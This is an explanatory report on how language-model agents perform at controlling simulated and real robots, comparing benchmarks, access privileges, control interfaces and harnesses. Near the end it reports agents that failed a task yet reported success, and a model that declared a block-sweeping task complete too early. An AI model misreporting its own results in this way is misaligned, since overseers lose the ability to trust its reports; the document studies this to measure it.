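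In one task, a two-armed mobile robot has to carry three sheets of plywood in from a garden. With Privileged access, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote separate programs for gripping, opening the door and carrying, and tested each one in a running copy of the simulator, where it could reset after a fall. After 72 minutes it submitted motions that passed. In the Standard Setting, the same model picked up two sheets, then drove the robot backwards and sideways without checking the cameras. The robot hit a curb and tipped over.

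The published results cover a hard subset of 456 tasks. All have a Standard test, 391 also have a Privileged test, and 54 have a Realtime test. The team left out most tasks that looked easy or that GPT-6 Luna, a model from the same family as Astra, had solved in a trial run. Scores on the full exam would therefore be higher, and the selection may have removed tasks that suit the GPT-6 family.

### What eight agents solved

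| Model | Harness | Standard (456) | Privileged (391) | Realtime (54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity CLI | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | Claude Code | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity CLI | 6.4% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Claude Code | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
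| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Claude Code | 2.4% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Of the 391 tasks with both settings, Astra solved 303 (77%) with Privileged access and 116 (30%) under Standard rules. Under Standard rules, it failed 191 of the tasks it solved with Privileged access and solved only four that it failed with Privileged access.

Performance fell by more than half, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their Standard and Privileged scores. Agreement was weaker on individual tasks. Of the tests that Opus solved, Astra solved 92% in the Privileged setting but only 59% in the Standard setting. Some of these differences are due to luck, since each agent made a single attempt. Astra's overall lead over Opus in the Standard setting probably isn't, because Astra solved 86 tests that Opus failed, while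 Opus solved 47 that Astra failed.

Scores on office work don't predict this ranking well. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests models on 122 long professional tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 each completed 43.4% and Astra completed 42.6%, a difference of one task. On the robots, Astra solved more than three times as many Standard tests as Kimi. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, since Kimi did the office work in its own harness at maximum reasoning effort and the robot tasks in Claude Code at high effort. Cameras and missing resets can't explain the whole gap, because Kimi also solved fewer than half as many tasks as Astra with Privileged access.

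### Adding back exact positions and second tries

The Privileged Setting removes several limits at once. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues ran Astra under the normal rules and then restored one or two privileges at a time.

The baseline was 28% on the 391 tasks, slightly below Astra's 30% because 50 of the tasks, in which timing is essential, ran under Realtime rules. When the agent could ask for the exact position, size and speed of every object, success rose to 45%. When it instead had unlimited resets and could save the state of the simulation and return to it later, success was 53%. With both privileges, Astra solved 68%.

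| What Astra received | All 391 tasks | The 50 Realtime tests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rules | 28% | 30% |
| Exact object state | 45% | 38% |
| Resets and saved states | 53% | 64% |
| Both | 68% | 80% |
| Full Privileged Setting | 77% | 84% |

Exact state alone closes about a third of the gap between 28% and 77%, resets alone close about half, and the two together close about four-fifths. The remaining nine points may come from other features of the Privileged Setting, such as ready-made planning routines and the ability to advance the physics one step at a time.

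Much of the benefit of resets seems to come from the saved states. Two-thirds of Astra's 206 successes in the reset run came in an episode that started from a saved state, and only 14% came in the first episode. Astra solved about 7% of the tasks in the first episode, far below its baseline, so it was evidently using the early episodes for practice.

A simple calculation shows why saved states help so much. Suppose a task has n stages, each stage works with probability p, and a failed stage spoils the attempt. The chance of finishing in one go is pⁿ. An agent that has to start again from the beginning after each failure needs, on average,

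(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ)

stage attempts to finish. An agent that can return to the moment before the failed stage needs only n/p. With five stages and p = 0.5, the chance of finishing in one go is 3%. Starting over takes 62 stage attempts on average, while returning to a saved state takes 10. The core tasks have 5.6 stages on average, so the example is a realistic length, although it assumes that the agent notices each failure.

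A coding agent works under conditions much closer to the Privileged Setting than to the Standard one. It can read an error message, restore a file and run the program again, and the verifier usually checks only the final state. So if a model completes 80% of its software tasks but 30% of its robot tasks, some of the drop may come from losing exact information and the chance to undo mistakes, rather than from the robot's body. On the same robot tasks, Astra's completion rate was 40 percentage points higher with both than without them.

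The experiment doesn't show that software scores would fall by a similar amount under the same limits. Researchers could test this by preventing the agent from restoring files or rerunning commands in a set of terminal tasks.

The 53% for resets also depends on a verifier that signals success. In most suites, the episode ends when the agent succeeds, so an agent with unlimited resets can keep trying until that happens. A robot in a real kitchen usually has neither the signal nor the resets. Hiding the signal made little difference under the normal rules, where Astra scored 31% without it. But Wang and colleagues didn't test hiding it from an agent with unlimited resets, which would gain the most from it.

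### Why exact positions don't thread a rope

The team had coding agents divide 427 of the core tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge or putting a tomato in it, and label the stage where each attempt failed. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the labels and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them.

Moving from Privileged access to Standard rules raised failure rates more at precise stages than at coarse ones. A precise stage needs a tight fit, an exact pose or path, or contact with a moving object. A coarse stage needs only a grasp, a rough location, or a door that ends up open or closed. With Privileged access, attempts failed at 22% of the stages they reached, for both types. Under Standard rules, they failed at 56% of precise stages and 38% of coarse ones. The failure rate rose from 34% to 80% for assembling parts, but only from 1% to 2% for pressing something. When the comparison includes only stages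 that the same agent reached in both settings, the difference is smaller, with failure rates rising 25 points for precise stages and 15 for coarse ones.

One stage that requires precision is fitting a fan's front guard, which has to be within 5 degrees of the fan's axis. Under Standard rules, Opus held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the axis and pushed, which moved the whole fan.

The controlled runs show which privilege helps with which kind of stage. The table gives the share of Astra's failed baseline tests that it solved in each later run. The run with the hidden success signal roughly measures how many failures a plain second attempt would fix.

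| Run | Failures at precise stages (91) | Failures at coarse stages (97) |
|---|---|---|
| Success signal hidden | 19% | 14% |
| Exact object state | 21% | 34% |
| Resets and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |
| Full Privileged Setting | 73% | 60% |

Exact positions helped Astra put things in roughly the right place, but in stages that required precision, they helped hardly more than another attempt did. This is probably because an agent can't tell from positions alone how a rope will bend or how a key will slip in the gripper. It can learn this by trying if it gets more than one attempt.

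Gao and colleagues found something similar in their simulated laboratory, where agents had done much better when software carried out the physical operations. Giving the agents exact depth measurements and a planner that steers the arm around obstacles changed success rates by at most 10 points. Ready-made skills for grasping, carrying and placing helped more, raising the four weaker agents' results by 10 to 27 points on the experiments that require a measurement.

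Weaker agents often fail earlier in both tests, before they have a secure grip on an object. In the exam, the five weaker agents never made the necessary contact in 17–24% of their failed Standard and Realtime attempts, compared with 7–10% for the three strongest. In the laboratory, slipped grasps, toppled parts and missed keys caused 45–62% of the weaker agents' failures and 19–28% of the strongest agents'. About half of the strongest agents' failures there happened after they had collected enough readings, for example because they misread a digit or didn't put the equipment back.

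These results don't show which actions are hard in general. When Wang and colleagues ranked pairs of stage types by their failure rates in all suites but one, the ranking held in the remaining suite only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, agents tended to get stuck at the same point in a given task. In one task, a robot has to catch a thrown ball in a cup, pour it out and catch it again. Under Standard rules, seven of the eight agents made the first catch, and all seven failed at the second.

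### When the simulation keeps running

On the 54 tasks with both Standard and Realtime tests, all three leading agents did worse when the simulation didn't wait for them.

| Model | Standard | Realtime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

Gemini's loss is too large to be chance, though a content filter cut off nine of its Realtime attempts and may explain part of it. The six-task losses of Astra and Opus are less certain, because if either agent did better on even one task in Realtime, chance alone would produce such an uneven split at least 7% of the time. In Realtime, 63% of the tests were not solved by any agent, compared with 50% of the Standard tests of the same tasks.

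The rules also changed how agents chose to control the robot. In a sample of 1,489 attempts, 61% of those in the Standard Setting used direct control. With Privileged access, 82% used code control, since a program can calculate a motion from exact positions. In the Realtime Setting, 97% used a program, because a model replies too slowly to control a racket directly.

In a Realtime badminton match, Astra wrote a program that followed the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. Astra won 11–4. The program made every stroke, but the test was still agentic because Astra read the program's records and revised the program whenever play paused.

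An agent can also train its own policy network to control the robot, but agents rarely did so. The main exception was a soccer match between pairs of humanoid robots, which comes in two versions. One provides a graphics processor (a chip suited to training networks), a training library and practice copies of the match, while the other has only ordinary processors.

| Soccer match, Standard and Realtime attempts | Attempts | Trained a policy | Won |
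|---|---|---|---|
| With graphics processor and training tools | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| With ordinary processors only | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All four winners used policies they had trained. Astra won 10–8 with the training tools. Without them, it wrote a walking program by hand, its robots fell 59 times, and it lost 3–13. The version with the tools also includes an example of how to train a walking policy, so the result doesn't show how much the graphics processor itself contributed.

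With Privileged access, agents won five of 16 matches, but every winner reused the opponent's walking network, which came with the simulator. Those wins are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent can teach a robot to walk, and they show that full access can provide shortcuts as well as remove obstacles.

### A different harness, a different winner

Wang and colleagues also ran the three strongest models in each other's harnesses, on all 456 Standard tests.

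| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% | – |

Astra's score fell 12 points when it moved from Codex to Claude Code, which is more than its lead over Opus when each ran in its own harness. Astra ranked first of the three models in Codex but last in Claude Code. A ranking of models on robot tasks can therefore depend on the harness, as it did on terminal tasks.

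Astra's lower score in Claude Code may be partly due to the adapter it needed, since Codex and Claude Code are each designed for their own company's models. However, Opus also needed an adapter to run in Codex, and its score didn't drop. Gemini may have scored lower in Google's own Antigravity CLI because that tool ends the session when a content filter blocks a reply, while Codex resends the request.

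### Requests a robot should refuse

One of the new suites, the Embodied Safety Exam, mixes hazardous requests with similar harmless ones. The agent has to refuse the hazardous requests, even when the danger is hidden or appears only during the task, and carry out the harmless ones. The verifier checks what physically happens in the simulation, so a verbal refusal doesn't help an agent that has already caused the harm.

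The eight agents did badly in this suite, with 314 of their roughly 400 attempts included in the analysis of failures. About a quarter of these failures involved breaking a rule of the task, compared with 3% of failures across all suites. Some attempts completed every stage but still failed, mostly because the agent broke a rule. Astra wasn't reliably the best here. Of the 50 core tests, it failed 13 that Opus or Gemini 4 Argon solved, more than in any other suite.

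These figures count failures on both hazardous and harmless requests, so they don't show how often an agent did something dangerous. The three strongest agents did much better in ManiGuard, a suite whose instructions state the safety rules. They succeeded in at least 60% of their attempts, though its core has only seven tests. Following a stated rule may be easier for them than recognising an unstated danger.

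### A second test with 84 tasks

In October, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) released RobotWorld, which provides a check on these results. Its 84 tasks come from 20 earlier projects. The simulation paused while the models were thinking, as in the Standard Setting, but they had to use direct control. They could write programs to analyse images or calculate a motion, but not to run the robot.

| Model | Fixed arms and hands (38) | Arms on a moving base (20) | Walking and balance (11) | Driving (11) | Flying (4) | All (84) |
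|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The five models together solved 21 tasks and left 63 unsolved. As in the exam, Astra and Opus were far ahead of the rest and solved partly different tasks. Astra did better at tasks that depend on position or contact, such as inserting a plug. Opus did better at keeping things balanced and at acting on moving targets. In one task, Opus used a drone to keep a ball in the air for 15 hits, while Astra managed three.

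Astra's lead of three tasks could easily be chance, since it solved eight tasks that Opus failed and Opus solved five that Astra failed. The rules may also have favoured Astra. RobotWorld limits how many steps a model can spend on analysis without moving the robot, and Yang and colleagues set those limits using Astra's runs. Opus normally does more analysis. When stacking blocks, the two models placed the first block after almost the same amount of movement, but Opus needed twice as many tool calls and later ran out of its allowance.

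RobotWorld also shows that a model can be wrong when it has to decide for itself whether it has finished. Kimi K3 declared a block-sweeping task complete too early, then spent its last 69 commands raising and lowering an empty arm without moving the blocks.

### One attempt in a frozen scene

Each agent made only one attempt per test in both benchmarks. This weakens comparisons between individual tasks, because 14–19% of Astra's failures at coarse and precise stages became successes in a run that changed only the success signal. The single attempt matters less for the gap between 77% and 30%, which is based on 391 tasks. Some unsolved tasks may be impossible. Of the exam's 1,156 tasks, 392 have no reference solution, and RobotWorld also lacks one for some tasks.

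A reset in the exam restores exactly the same scene, so an agent can find a motion that works only there. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that guards against this. A model practises each task five times on a simulated humanoid, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This is closer to what a robot's owner would want, which is practice that carries over to new situations.

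All the exam's results come from simulation except for one small demonstration, in which Astra and Opus each used a physical arm to guide a metal loop along a bent wire. A trial ended if the loop touched the wire. Over eight trials, Astra's average progress along the wire rose from 65% in the first four to 94% in the last four, and Opus's rose from 35% to 63%. Both models seem to have benefited from practice on real hardware, but each had only one series of trials, so the improvement could also be luck.

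## How the control interface changes a model's robot score

The agents in the embodied exam chose how to move the robot, so their scores partly reflect how well they chose. In two other projects from 2026, researchers chose the control interfaces and tested the same models with different ones. The interfaces range from setting the force of every motor to steering a robot that a trained network keeps upright. The models are older than those in the exam, so the differences between interfaces are more informative than the scores themselves.

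### One grasp written in two ways

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on writing programs for simulated robot arms. The seven tasks were lifting a cube, stacking one cube on another, rearranging a stack, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing over an object with two arms. Earlier researchers had given models very convenient commands, such as one that stacks a list of objects in order. Calling this command shows that a model understood the instruction, but it is little evidence that the model can control an arm. Fu and colleagues therefore tested the models with two sets of commands.

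With the high-level commands, grasping a red cube takes three lines:

```
pos, quat = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
goto_pose(pos, quat, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
```

With the low-level commands, the same grasp looks roughly like this:

```
cam = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
rgb, depth = cam["images"]["rgb"], cam["images"]["depth"]
found = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "red cube")
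mask = max(found, key=lambda f: f["score"])["mask"]
grips, scores = plan_grasp(depth, cam["intrinsics"], mask)
grip = cam["pose_mat"] @ grips[scores.argmax()]
pos, quat = grip[:3, 3], to_quaternion(grip[:3, :3])
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos + [0, 0, 0.1], quat))
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos, quat))
close_gripper()
```

The longer program takes a picture, then has one network outline the cube and another propose ways to grip it. It picks the proposal with the highest score and converts it from the camera's coordinates to the room's by multiplying it by a matrix. It then works out the joint angles that bring the hand to a point 10 cm above the cube and then down onto it. The function `to_quaternion`, which rewrites an orientation as four numbers, isn't among the commands, so the model has to write it too. A wrong sign in one of these steps can send the hand to the wrong place without producing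 an error message.

Checking the result takes similar work. A pixel in column u and row v, at depth z, lies at

((u − c₁)z / f₁, (v − c₂)z / f₂, z)

relative to the camera, where c₁ and c₂ are the coordinates of the image centre and f₁ and f₂ are the focal lengths in pixels. One model's program converted the cube's pixels in this way and averaged their heights. If the average was below 15 cm, it concluded that the cube was still on the table and repeated the grasp.

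### Eight conditions and an expert's score

Fu and colleagues combined the two sets of commands with different kinds of feedback. Each model attempted each task 100 times in each condition.

| Condition | Commands | Information about the scene | Programs per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator | One |
| S2 | High-level | Camera and depth data, through detection software | One |
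| S3 | Low-level, with examples of their use | As in S2 | One |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | As in S2 | One |
| M1 | High-level | As in S2, plus the program's printed output and error messages | Several |
| M2 | High-level | As in M1, plus raw images | Several |
| M3 | High-level | As in M1, plus a written description of the scene and of what changed | Several |
| M4 | Low-level, with examples | As in M3 | Several |

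Only conditions M1 to M4 are agentic settings, and in these the robot's surroundings don't reset between programs.

Average success rose at each step from S4 to S1, as the commands became more convenient and the information more exact. Programs with low-level commands crashed more often, but this explains only part of the difference, because many ran to the end and still failed.

For comparison, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote programs with the same commands. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of attempts on average, and no model matched this with a single program in S4. Part of the gap comes from practice, because the experts could run and fix their programs before the final test, while the models had only one reply. The experts spent a few hours on the simple tasks and two to three weeks on each of the hardest, such as inserting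 the peg. Gemini 3 Pro's reply for cube stacking took between 7 and 24 seconds.

Training on the interface can close much of the gap. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, by rewarding it for programs that completed the task in simulation.

| Task (condition S2) | Experts' program | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 93% | 25% | 80% |
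| Stack two cubes | 73% | 4% | 44% |
| Wipe up a spill | 100% | 30% | 93% |

Before training, one of Qwen's programs for stacking a red cube on a green one opened the hand at the green cube without first picking up the red one. After training, the program grasped the red cube first and used the cubes' measured sizes to calculate how high to place it. The trained model also stacked cubes with a physical arm in 19 of 25 attempts, up from 3. The gain shows that a model's score with an unfamiliar interface can be far below what it could achieve with the same commands. Because the researchers tested the model on the tasks it had practised, the gain isn't evidence of a general skill with robots.

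Most models also did better when they could read error messages and try again (M1) than when they had to write a single program (S2). Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level commands and feedback (M4) than with high-level commands and a single program (S2), so for this model, seeing the result and trying again more than made up for the lack of high-level commands. It did about as well in M4 as with high-level commands and the same feedback (M3). Attempts with feedback took longer. An attempt at cube stacking lasted 20 seconds in S2 and almost two minutes in M3.

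Fu and colleagues then built an agent that used the low-level commands, the written descriptions and nine helper functions that models had written in earlier successful programs. At each turn, it combined several candidate programs into one. It matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks. This comparison favours the agent because it could look at the result and write another program, while the experts' programs ran only once.

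### Descriptions that beat pictures

Giving the models raw images after each program (M2) lowered their success compared with text output alone (M1), while written descriptions of the same scene (M3) raised it.

Gemini 3 Pro described the scene in relation to the task before the first program. After each program, it compared the new image with the previous one and judged whether the task was complete. In a trial with a physical arm, the agent was told to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the cubes were stacked with blue at the bottom, yellow in the middle and green on top. According to the description, the yellow and green cubes had to be moved first, and the agent wrote a program that moved them.

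Fu and colleagues suggest that models are rarely trained on code and pictures of robots together, so they have difficulty using an image while writing a program. This is plausible, but the descriptions also gave more help than the images did, because a weak model received a strong model's reading of the scene and its judgment of whether the task was complete. Separating these effects would require each model to describe the scene itself before writing code.

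The advantage of descriptions may also be disappearing. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) replaced the images in its own robot tests with descriptions by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini's own performance fell by more. The descriptions evidently left out spatial details that the newer models could get from the images.

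### From motor torques to a trained gait

In a study Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested 12 models with a wider range of bodies and interfaces. The bodies included a pendulum, a one-legged hopper, a four-legged Unitree Go2 (a robot dog with 12 joints), a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, and a robot arm.

| Interface | What the model does | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Sets the motors' forces step by step | Claude Opus 4.6 kept the simulated dog balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
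| Code control | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Three Claude models kept the dog balanced for almost two seconds |
| Training a policy | Designs a reward and a network, then trains it | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies for legged robots |
| Using a pretrained policy | Steers a network that already walks or handles objects | Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |

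No model got the humanoid to stand up from the ground, whether it set the motors directly, wrote a program or trained a policy. Berman and colleagues conclude that models could control this body only through a pretrained policy.

The ranking of the models also depended on the interface. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote balancing programs for the robot dog that were about as good as those of the best Claude models, but they were far behind when they had to set the motors directly. In a pinball game where the model has to keep a ball in the air, GPT-5.4 did relatively badly both when it controlled the game directly and when it wrote code to do so, but it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy. A ranking can therefore fail to transfer even between two ways of controlling the same robot.

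The tests would also have shown much less progress between model generations if each model had been given only one attempt. First attempts at the pendulum and the pinball game were about equally good across generations, except that Mythos Preview started better on the pendulum. Newer Claude models did better than older ones on later attempts because they learned more from their failures.

### Too slow for balance

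Language models respond far too slowly to keep a legged robot upright by direct control. Berman and colleagues estimate that this takes about 83 commands per second, which is 200 to 400 times the rate of models that answer without reasoning first (0.2 to 0.4 per second).

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Interval between commands when balancing a legged robot | 0.012 seconds |
| A short sequence of movements from π₀, a VLA | 0.07 seconds |
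| One movement from OpenVLA, another VLA | 0.17 seconds |
| A language model's reply to text, without reasoning | 2–8 seconds |
| The same with one or two images | 5–15 seconds |
| A reply from Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 with high reasoning effort | 15–60 seconds, sometimes up to 180 |

Berman and colleagues took the language models' times in the last three rows from their logs and didn't run a formal study of speed. The VLA times are published figures that Fu and colleagues quote.

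A falling robot would hit the ground long before the model's next command, since an object dropped from 30 cm lands in a quarter of a second. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the model generated its reply. At 83 commands per second, two seconds of balance take 166 commands, or 7 to 14 minutes of waiting at the speeds above. The direct-control scores for legged robots show what a model could do if it were much faster, and no current model could reproduce them on a physical robot.

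Code and pretrained policies avoid the problem because they handle the balancing faster than the model can. A program can read the sensors and adjust the motors hundreds of times between two replies from the model. This is also why agents in the exam's Realtime setting almost always used programs. An arm bolted to a table doesn't need to balance, so Berman and colleagues let that simulation keep running.

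### An arm with and without a cursor

The arm tests used 40 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Under direct control, the model looked at an image and the gripper's force readings, then chose a small movement of the hand. It didn't receive the positions of the objects. Each model made 200 attempts. Mythos Preview had the most successes, with 11 (5.5%), and several models had none.

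The models often completed part of a task. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and corrections. A score for partial progress could have ranked Opus 4.6 higher.

Berman and colleagues then tried to find out what the models were missing. Adding a depth image, which showed the distance to every point, made little difference, as did labelling the objects. A cursor helped more. It was a small red cross that the model could move over the image from the gripper's camera, and it showed which object lay under it and how far away that object was. On ten of the tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success from 6% to 32%, or from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts. The model, the arm and the tasks were the same, so locating objects must have been a large part of the difficulty. The depth image contained similar information,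 but the model had to read distances from its colours, whereas the cursor gave the distance to the point the model chose.

A model from the same period completed most of LIBERO when given still more help. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's general software for building agents. The agent received the exact positions of all objects and wrote programs that moved the robot's hand to chosen coordinates. It solved 84.9% of 120 LIBERO tasks with unlimited attempts, and 70.6% with at most ten attempts per task.

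The 5.5% and 84.9% are both LIBERO results, but Berman and colleagues counted the share of attempts that succeeded, while Tsui and colleagues counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They also used different sets of tasks. Even so, the contrast is consistent with the exam, where exact positions and resets together more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's success, though they didn't help with every task. On another benchmark, Opus 4.5 never managed to insert a peg, which requires sub-centimetre precision.

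### Steering a robot dog

To test navigation, Berman and colleagues gave the models a pretrained policy that made the simulated dog walk. The models set only its forward, sideways and turning speeds, and received images from a front camera. The 11 tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, returning to the start after all landmarks had vanished, and reaching a goal behind invisible walls.

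Mythos Preview had the best average score, 54 out of 100, while Opus 4.6 scored 38 to 40 depending on its reasoning setting. The models mostly failed when they had to remember where they were or plan a long route in advance. In one task, they received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to give all the commands before the robot dog started walking. They improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never finished, even with 20 practice runs, so they had apparently learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan from a map.

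As with the arm, a small piece of exact information helped. Every model tested scored higher when given the dog's heading in degrees. A view from behind the dog raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The same aid can therefore change the gap between two models even when the robot and its gait stay the same.

Berman and colleagues repeated some of this on a physical Go2, the robot dog that Anthropic had used in its Project Fetch experiments. The dog started about 7.6 metres from the marked table, facing away, and had to stop within a metre of it. Models usually turned until the table was in view and then walked towards it, but many stopped too early. Older models drifted to one side and reported that they were getting closer while walking away. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for the table's reflection in a glass door until the researchers stopped it.

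Visual aids sometimes caused new mistakes. A green cross in the centre of Opus 4.6's picture helped the model detect when it was drifting off course in a hallway. But the model treated a small bin to the left of the cross as out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the robot dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

No model completed a loop of the office corridors, whatever harness or aids it had. Models walked past openings or acted as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't. The trials were informal and had few repetitions, so they don't give success rates. They still suggest that the navigation errors in simulation also occur on a physical robot, where the pretrained policy again handled the walking.

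### When a supervisor gets in the way

Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a pretrained VLA policy that turns images and an instruction into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

All the models did far better on the 40 LIBERO tasks with MolmoAct than without it, but worse than MolmoAct on its own. This seems to be mainly because they rejected MolmoAct's good proposals. Mythos Preview, the best model under direct control, did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

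A simple calculation shows why supervising a good policy is difficult. Suppose the policy alone succeeds with probability q. The supervisor spoils a share h of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescues a share g of those that would have failed. Success then changes by

(1 − q)g − qh.

If the policy alone succeeds 90% of the time and the supervisor spoils 5% of those successes, the supervisor has to rescue 45% of the failures to keep the success rate at 90%. If the policy alone never succeeds, supervision can't lower the success rate.

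Berman and colleagues' second test used three new tasks, set in familiar scenes, that MolmoAct could not complete alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Each model had 36 attempts and the baseline was zero, so this is good evidence that a strong model can sometimes help a failing policy succeed, but not that adding such a model improves a robot overall.

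To be useful, a supervising model has to detect when it should intervene. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on the new tasks as on the familiar ones, so they apparently couldn't distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted most proposals on the familiar tasks but far fewer on the new ones. They detected that MolmoAct was failing, though they often couldn't correct it.

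### Ready-made tools for newer models

The effect of the interface persists in recent models. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on five simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including pouring, stacking blocks and folding clothes. With direct control, the model chose each position of the robot's fingertips. With tools, one call carried out a complete movement, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. Two of the models also wrote programs that used the same tools and ran without further decisions by the model.

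| Model (25 attempts per condition) | Direct control | Program written in advance | Tools, with a decision after each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 24% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 24% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | – | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | – | 48% |

The tools raised the success rate only when the models could see the result of each call before choosing the next. Opus 5.5 and Astra together succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts this way, compared with 12 with direct control and 12 with programs written in advance. Like Fu and colleagues' results, this suggests that good commands and feedback work best together. Astra's attempts were also faster with tools because it made decisions less often, averaging 9.4 minutes compared with 13.8 minutes with direct control.

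Tools also narrowed the gap between the models' success rates. Opus 5.5 succeeded four times as often as DeepSeek with direct control but only 1.25 times as often with tools. Much of the narrowing comes from a block-swapping task for which the tools included a nearly complete procedure. The models solved it in 19 of 20 attempts with tools and in none without. On the other four tasks, Opus succeeded four times as often as DeepSeek with direct control and about 1.6 times as often with tools.

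### Inflated skill or understated capability

These results support two opposite complaints about robot tests. Fu and colleagues worry that helpful commands make a model look more skilled than it is, because the people who wrote the commands have already solved the hard parts. They recommend judging general-purpose agents mainly with low-level commands. Berman and colleagues worry that testing the model alone understates what the whole system can do, because anyone who puts a model in charge of a robot will probably also give it a good controller.

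Results with MolmoAct support the first complaint. A model scores much higher when it supervises this policy on familiar tasks than when it controls the robot directly, but the policy would have done even better without the model. Ge and colleagues' block-swapping tool is another example. In such cases, it is useful to compare the model's score with what the interface achieves alone or with a weak model, because only the difference can be credited to the model.

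The cursor supports the second. It doesn't choose a movement or suggest a plan, and a robot's owner could easily add one. An evaluator who tested Mythos Preview only without the cursor would have concluded that the model hardly ever completes a task, when it could complete about a third of ten tasks with the cursor. This matters most in safety evaluations, where underestimating a system is more dangerous than overestimating it.

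Some models may also be able to build the missing interface themselves. *RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five kitchen tasks with three interfaces: basic cameras and robot commands, the same with added software for detecting and grasping objects, and a third version that also gave exact positions. The additions helped most models, but GPT-6 Astra did well with the basic version and gained little from them. Tools helped Astra more in Ge and colleagues' tests, raising its success by 36 points, but direct control there required Astra to choose every movement in a new session. The kitchen agents had up to eight hours to practise and write their own code, and in that time Astra could probably write much of the software that people would otherwise supply.

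The choice of interface can decide how a model's robot score compares with its software score. A command that opens a file is more like telling a robot to "pick up the plate" than specifying a series of small hand movements. Comparing a desktop score of 85% with the arm's 5.5% therefore also compares high-level commands with low-level ones. A fairer test would use commands of similar scope in both settings and report the low-level robot score separately.

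### Knowing when a task is finished

An interface can also hide whether a model can detect its own success, for example by ending the episode when the task is complete. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by never showing the agent the verifier's result and requiring it to state at the end whether it completed the task. The agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot through commands and programs, using colour images but no depth sensor or object detector. Nine combinations of model and harness attempted each of 25 tasks three times, with success rates from 2.7% to 73.3%.

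| Result (75 attempts each) | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the standard harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Failed and reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed but reported success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed without giving a verdict | 3 | 11 | 18 |

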